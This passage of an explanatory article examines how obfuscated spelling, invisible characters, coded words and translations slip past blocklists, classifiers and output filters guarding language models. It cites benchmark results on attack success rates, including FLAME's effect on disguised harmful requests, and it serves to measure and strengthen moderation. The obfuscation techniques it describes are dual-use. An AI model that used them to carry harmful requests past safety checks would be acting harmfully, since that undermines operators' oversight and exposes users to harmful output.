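The product is exact if each probability is measured only on requests that met the earlier conditions. Testers often measure each probability on different texts and then multiply the averages. That works only if the conditions are independent, which is unlikely.

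A heavier disguise is harder for both the filter and the model. Suppose half the requests have a light disguise, so that the filter misses 20 per cent of them and the model understands them all. The other half have a heavy disguise, so that the filter misses them all and the model understands 40 per cent. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.42. But the share of requests that both pass the filter and make sense to the model is only

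0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.30

The model's refusals and the later check can also fail on the same requests, for example because developers trained both on similar examples. Suppose half of the requests look harmless to both, so that the model complies with 40 per cent of them and the check passes 60 per cent of the answers. The model refuses the other half, and the check would have stopped any answers to them. Across all requests, the model complies with 20 per cent and the check would pass 30 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 6 per cent, but the share of requests that get past both is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 per cent.

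With both kinds of dependence, 3.6 per cent of requests succeed (0.30 × 0.12) instead of 2.5 per cent. The two errors partly cancel here but may not elsewhere. An operator can find the real figure only by sending disguised requests through the whole service.

*RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models as investigators for a content platform. Each model had to recover a web address from a disguised Chinese message, then judge whether the website broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 62.8 per cent of 600 websites correctly, or 60.8 per cent when a judgement counted only if the model had also recovered the address. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 55.2 to 25.7 per cent under the same condition.

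### How well models read disguised spelling

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could restore sentences from recent news after all the letters within each word were shuffled. GPT-4 removed more than 95 per cent of the edit distance between the scrambled and original sentences. Other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, came close to GPT-4 only when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

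Scrambled English is readable partly because few words have exactly the same letters as another word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for words that become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". In a large collection of British English, this affected only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words.

Context usually settles the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo removed such words from 2.6 million sentences, and the language model BERT ranked the right word above the one it could be confused with 96.6 per cent of the time. The test doesn't show how well BERT reads scrambled text, because the rest of each sentence was spelled normally.

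A filter could use the same fact by sorting the inner letters of every word and every blocklist entry. "Bnaana" and "banana" would both become "baanna" and match, and few entries would also match a different word.

Inserted characters are still a serious obstacle for some newer models. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied them in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* as a way to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. They put invisible characters after every visible one in school maths problems and counted how many the models still solved.

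| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Text length also mattered. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B's score with one invisible character fell from 57.5 to 22.3 per cent. Within a model family, larger models generally did better than smaller ones. An operator therefore can't use a single figure from a published test for "the model understands it" in the chain.

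The extra characters did more damage than the unusual subword tokens they cause. In a separate test, Zhuo and colleagues gave models the original problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent, so a large model apparently doesn't need a word's usual tokens to recover it. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy fell much further, from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent.

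A filter that deletes ignorable characters would restore all of these problems exactly, including those that Qwen3-30B could hardly solve. Without that step, the filter would miss the word, but this might do no harm because the model couldn't use the text either.

Models released in 2026 still differ widely in how well they restore obfuscated text. In the first step of *RiskChainBench*, ten models had to restore 3,600 Chinese messages containing altered characters, similar-sounding words and inserted symbols. The share of messages in which a model recovered the web address ranged from 35.2 per cent (Kimi K2.6) to 95.2 per cent (GPT-5.4). Recovering the full wording and purpose as well was harder, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so for 73.3 per cent of the messages.

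A model can restore nearly all of a message and still misread the part that matters. Kimi K3 made slightly fewer character errors than GPT-5.4 over the whole messages, but recovered only 84.6 per cent of the addresses. A model can misread a blocked keyword in the same way.

### Misreading and refusal

If a model gives no harmful answer to a disguised request, it may have refused or simply misunderstood. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, separated the two. Five small open models received 300 harmful requests in plain English and in six altered forms, which produced 10,500 answers. Three of the altered forms left the text easy for the models to read, and three made it hard. Grouped this way, the answers divide as follows:

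| Form of the request | Complied | Understood, gave no harmful help | Misunderstood | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Altered, easy to read | 18.1% | 79.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Altered, hard to read | 1.6% | 51.9% | 45.5% | 0.9% |

The models rarely complied with the hard-to-read requests, mainly because they didn't understand them. In 343 cases, a model had complied with the plain version of a request. Given the hard-to-read versions of those requests, the models misunderstood 75 per cent and responded safely to 16 per cent. Counting only harmful answers would have made this look like better safety.

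Some misreadings looked like successful answers. Mistral 7B wrote that it had decoded a message and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. Gemma 3 4B answered another request with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. A tester who checks only whether the model replied would count both replies as evasions, although neither model had correctly decoded the request.

The models usually understood requests in the easy-to-read forms but still gave no harmful help. Whether a model complied depended much more on the model than on the spelling. Mistral 7B complied with 91 per cent of the plain requests, while the other four models together complied with about 6 per cent. A filter's misses would therefore matter far more for Mistral than for the others.

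All five models have at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models might read the hard-to-read forms much better. An automated judge assigned most of the labels, and on these forms it used "misunderstood" more often than a human checker did. Maddula tested no harmless requests, so the study can't show whether the models had more trouble reading harmful text than other text in the same forms.

### Learned classifiers against lists

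Many services also run a classifier before or after the model. A classifier learns from examples and has no matching rule, so nobody can work out by hand what it will do with "b4nana". It may catch the word because its training data contained similar spellings or because the rest of the sentence is suspicious. A check such as Broken-Token may also flag the odd spelling itself. But a classifier can miss plain "banana" in a sentence unlike its examples, whereas a list with that entry always catches it.

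*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as moderators of Chinese text. It compared each model's decision on an original text with its decision on a version with visually altered characters. People could identify 99 per cent of the altered characters, even without context. Across 176,916 comparisons, the models kept 75.7 per cent of the decisions that had been correct on the original.

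Some versions altered only the words that determined the correct label, such as an insult. Others altered only the surrounding words, or both.

| Altered part of the text | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|
| Surrounding words only | 81.6% |
| Deciding words only | 77.3% |
| Both | 68.3% |

A blocklist containing the insult would match it regardless of the surrounding words, but more than 18 per cent of the models' correct decisions became incorrect when only those words changed. An evaluator who varies only the spelling of one keyword will therefore miss some of the changes that affect a classifier.

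Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points, because many decisions that had been wrong became right. Some of the changes probably come from unstable judgement rather than poor reading. The model restored the message well enough but still chose the wrong label in 26.5 to 38.9 per cent of all answers, depending on how strictly Wang and colleagues compared texts. People also found the labels hard to assign, and two annotators agreed only weakly before they settled their differences.

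The alterations made the models miss 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts and wrongly flag 4.7 points more of the harmless ones. With a blocklist, alterations usually increase only the misses, because altering a harmless word rarely produces a word on the list.

Replacing one model with another can reverse the main kind of error. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85 per cent of harmless content and missed 8 per cent of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10 per cent and missed 54 per cent. If each model checked the messages that the same blocklist let through, Llama would stop most of the harmful ones but also most of the harmless ones, while OLMo would miss about half of the harmful ones. This estimate assumes that the harmful messages a blocklist misses are typical of harmful content, and disguised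 text may not be.

### Checking the answer instead of the prompt

A language model can answer a disguised prompt in normal spelling. A user who asks about "b4nana bread" will probably get a recipe that spells "banana" normally, because models learn mostly from normally spelled text. An output filter can then catch the word without a rule that reads "4" as "a".

The moderation system FLAME converts every word of the model's answer to its dictionary form, then looks up every sequence of one, two or three words in a blocklist. For example, "My stomach hurts" produces the two-word sequences "I stomach" and "stomach hurt". FLAME blocks the answer if any sequence exactly matches an entry.

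Bakulin and colleagues built the list from messages on forbidden topics written by GigaChat Max, an unmoderated language model. The list has at least about 100,000 entries, and checking a message against it took an average of 4.3 milliseconds in use. Longer sequences help with words that are harmless on their own. FLAME's developers built it for a medical assistant that has to discuss alcohol and drugs, so they couldn't simply block those two words.

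FLAME's error rates on the test collection of 9,178 messages correspond to an accuracy of about 94 per cent. Bakulin and colleagues also sent disguised harmful requests to six models from 2024, with and without FLAME. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeded. The middle column includes the effect of any moderation built into the provider's service.

| Model | Without FLAME | With FLAME |
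|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Max | 27.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 47.2% |

An exact-match list cut the success rate to about a ninth for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, but only to half for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bakulin and colleagues note that FLAME works best on the model whose answers they used to build the list. This may explain the low figure for GigaChat, but it can't fully explain the weak result for Claude, because the list wasn't built from GPT-4o-mini's or DeepSeek's answers either.

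FLAME's recall on the test collection was 90.9 per cent, so an operator might have expected about 9 per cent of harmful answers to get through. The figures in the table are much higher, partly because repeated attempts give the list more chances to miss a harmful answer. The answers may also have used wording that was rare in the test collection, so the test recall and the table's figures are not interchangeable.

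Combining FLAME with GigaChat's own moderation lowered the attack success rate only slightly more than FLAME alone did. The two checks may miss the same answers, but FLAME alone had already left little room for improvement. Bakulin and colleagues consider the combination risky because it leads to more wrongful blocks.

A blocklist applied to a model's output loses its advantage if the answer also has unusual spelling or is in another language. In Maddula's test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote some Cyrillic text in response to 23 of 300 English requests that contained look-alike letters. A list of English entries wouldn't match those parts of the answers.

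### Models that misspell a forbidden word

A model can also misspell a blocked word when the user has spelled it normally. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) banned the tokens of certain words, much as the Taboo experiment did with its fixed bans. In the conversation Kim presents, the model wrote misspellings or similar words instead.

Banning tokens can lead a model to misspell a word, because the ban removes particular tokens and leaves the model's other probabilities mostly unchanged. If the token for "banana" is unavailable, the most likely alternative may be a shorter token that begins "bananna". Readers still recognize the word, but an output filter that requires an exact match misses it. Operators who ban tokens therefore have more reason to use approximate matching on the output.

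Kim gives one example and no error rate, so the paper shows only that the problem can occur.

Kim also tested a plain instruction, "Never output the word sandwich". Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters ignored it and repeated the sentence about sandwiches in their input. The test counted a failure when the string "sandwich" appeared, so a model could have passed by writing "sandwhich". Any evaluation that checks for a forbidden word by substring can miss misspellings in the same way.

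To keep the main model from starting on a forbidden topic, Kim added a smaller model that drafted the next ten tokens. If the draft touched on such a topic, the program lowered the probability of the draft's tokens in the main model. In Kim's example, this gave a coherent answer but reduced the speed from 10.1 to 3.5 tokens per second.

### Synonyms, coded words and translations

Even if a filter could reduce every spelling of "banana" to the same string, it would miss "Banane", "香蕉" and "the curved yellow fruit". These are not spellings of "banana", so no character rule can turn them into it. An operator can add them to the blocklist, but people can always find another paraphrase.

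*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) collects examples from Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps. The title phrase comes from 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī, "not tasty"), which sounds like 报吃 (bào chī, literally "newspaper eat") when said quickly. A reviewer wrote that literal meaning in English. The English phrase shares no characters with the original, and its dictionary forms are "newspaper" and "eat".

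A filter could convert Chinese text to its pronunciation and compare sounds, which would catch some codes of this kind. But reviewers also write 炒鸡 (chǎo jī, "fried chicken") for 超级 (chāo jí, "super"). A filter that ignored tones would treat the two as the same word, so a blocklist entry for either would match reviews that use 炒鸡 to mean fried chicken.

Once someone has deciphered a code, a list can help find it again. Wan and colleagues searched for known codes by string matching, added new ones as they found them, and repeated the search. The 900 coded reviews they collected contained only 184 different expressions. However, only about 37 per cent of the reviews they gathered after an apparently random initial set of 5,391 were coded.

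That initial set was every Chinese review in a collection of restaurant reviews, and only 19 of them, or 0.35 per cent, contained a code. The later search also included reviews whose English translation contained romanised Chinese, so the 37 per cent isn't the precision of the list alone, but it suggests that blocking on such expressions would stop many reviews that contain no code.

Language models can use the rest of the review to tell whether it is coded, with mixed success. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92 per cent of the coded reviews, but only 67 per cent of the reviews it flagged were coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79 per cent, and 77 per cent of the reviews it flagged were coded.

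Altered spelling is one of many ways to hide a meaning. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted indirect expressions into 11 classes, including metaphors, nicknames, emoji, descriptions and translations. They then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 to find such expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky.

With the 11 classes in the prompt, the models correctly decided whether a post contained an indirect expression for 83 to 84 per cent of posts, but they marked at most two thirds of the individual expressions. Two conventional classifiers, trained on words or short character sequences, classified 68 per cent of posts correctly when the keywords behind the test posts hadn't appeared in training. Always answering "no" would have been correct for 55 per cent, so the classifiers' training on known keywords was evidently of limited use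 for new ones.

Sometimes a message's meaning comes entirely from the conversation around it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes a case in which the games platform's chat filter replaced a user's insult with number signs. The user then wrote just "b", which would be impractical to put on a blocklist, and other players could infer the word from the earlier messages.

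An output filter can help with paraphrases for the same reason it helps with odd spellings. If somebody asks an assistant how to store "the curved yellow fruit", the answer will probably call it a banana. The filter won't help if the model keeps the user's wording, or if the message goes to another person rather than a model.

### What an outsider can infer from a block or a pass

An outside observer usually sees only whether an answer arrived. In the invented chain, 975 of the 1,000 requests fail. The keyword filter stops 400, the model misunderstands 180 and refuses 336, and a later check stops 59. An observer who attributed every failure to the keyword filter would be wrong about 575 of them, or 59 per cent.

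An observer can learn more from a useful answer. If the assistant explains how to ripen a "b4nana", no check blocked the text that time, and the model worked out the word. If the same sentence with plain "banana" fails every time, the spelling probably made the difference. They still can't tell whether a blocklist lacks a rule for the digit or a classifier gave the altered sentence a lower score.

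Further tests can make one explanation more likely:

- **Repeating the same text.** A plain blocklist gives the same result each time, so a mixture of blocks and passes points to a model, a classifier or a change in the service.
- **Changing the sentence around the word.** If even "The word banana has six letters" triggers a block, a list is more likely, although AutoMod's reaction to slurs shows that a learned system can behave in much the same way.
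- **Watching when the failure occurs.** If an answer appears and then vanishes, as in the DeepSeek anecdote, an output filter probably removed it.

A pass also doesn't prove that every check found the text harmless. Some filters only log their matches, and a classifier may have given a score just below its threshold. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts with probably harmful images that Bluesky's automatic moderation had missed. For 22 of them, the image classifier had given a score of at least 0.55 for a relevant category, which was too low to trigger a label. The researchers used an approximation of Bluesky's rules, so the live system may have treated a few of these posts differently.

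Missing answers can also distort an audit. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini to rate TikTok content. Gemini's safety layer refused about 1.1 per cent of the inputs, and empty responses and network errors left a few more unrated. Among inputs found by searching, the refusal rate was about 4.8 per cent for nudity and close to zero for gambling and dangerous challenges. Because the refused inputs went unrated, the audit underestimated how common nudity was.
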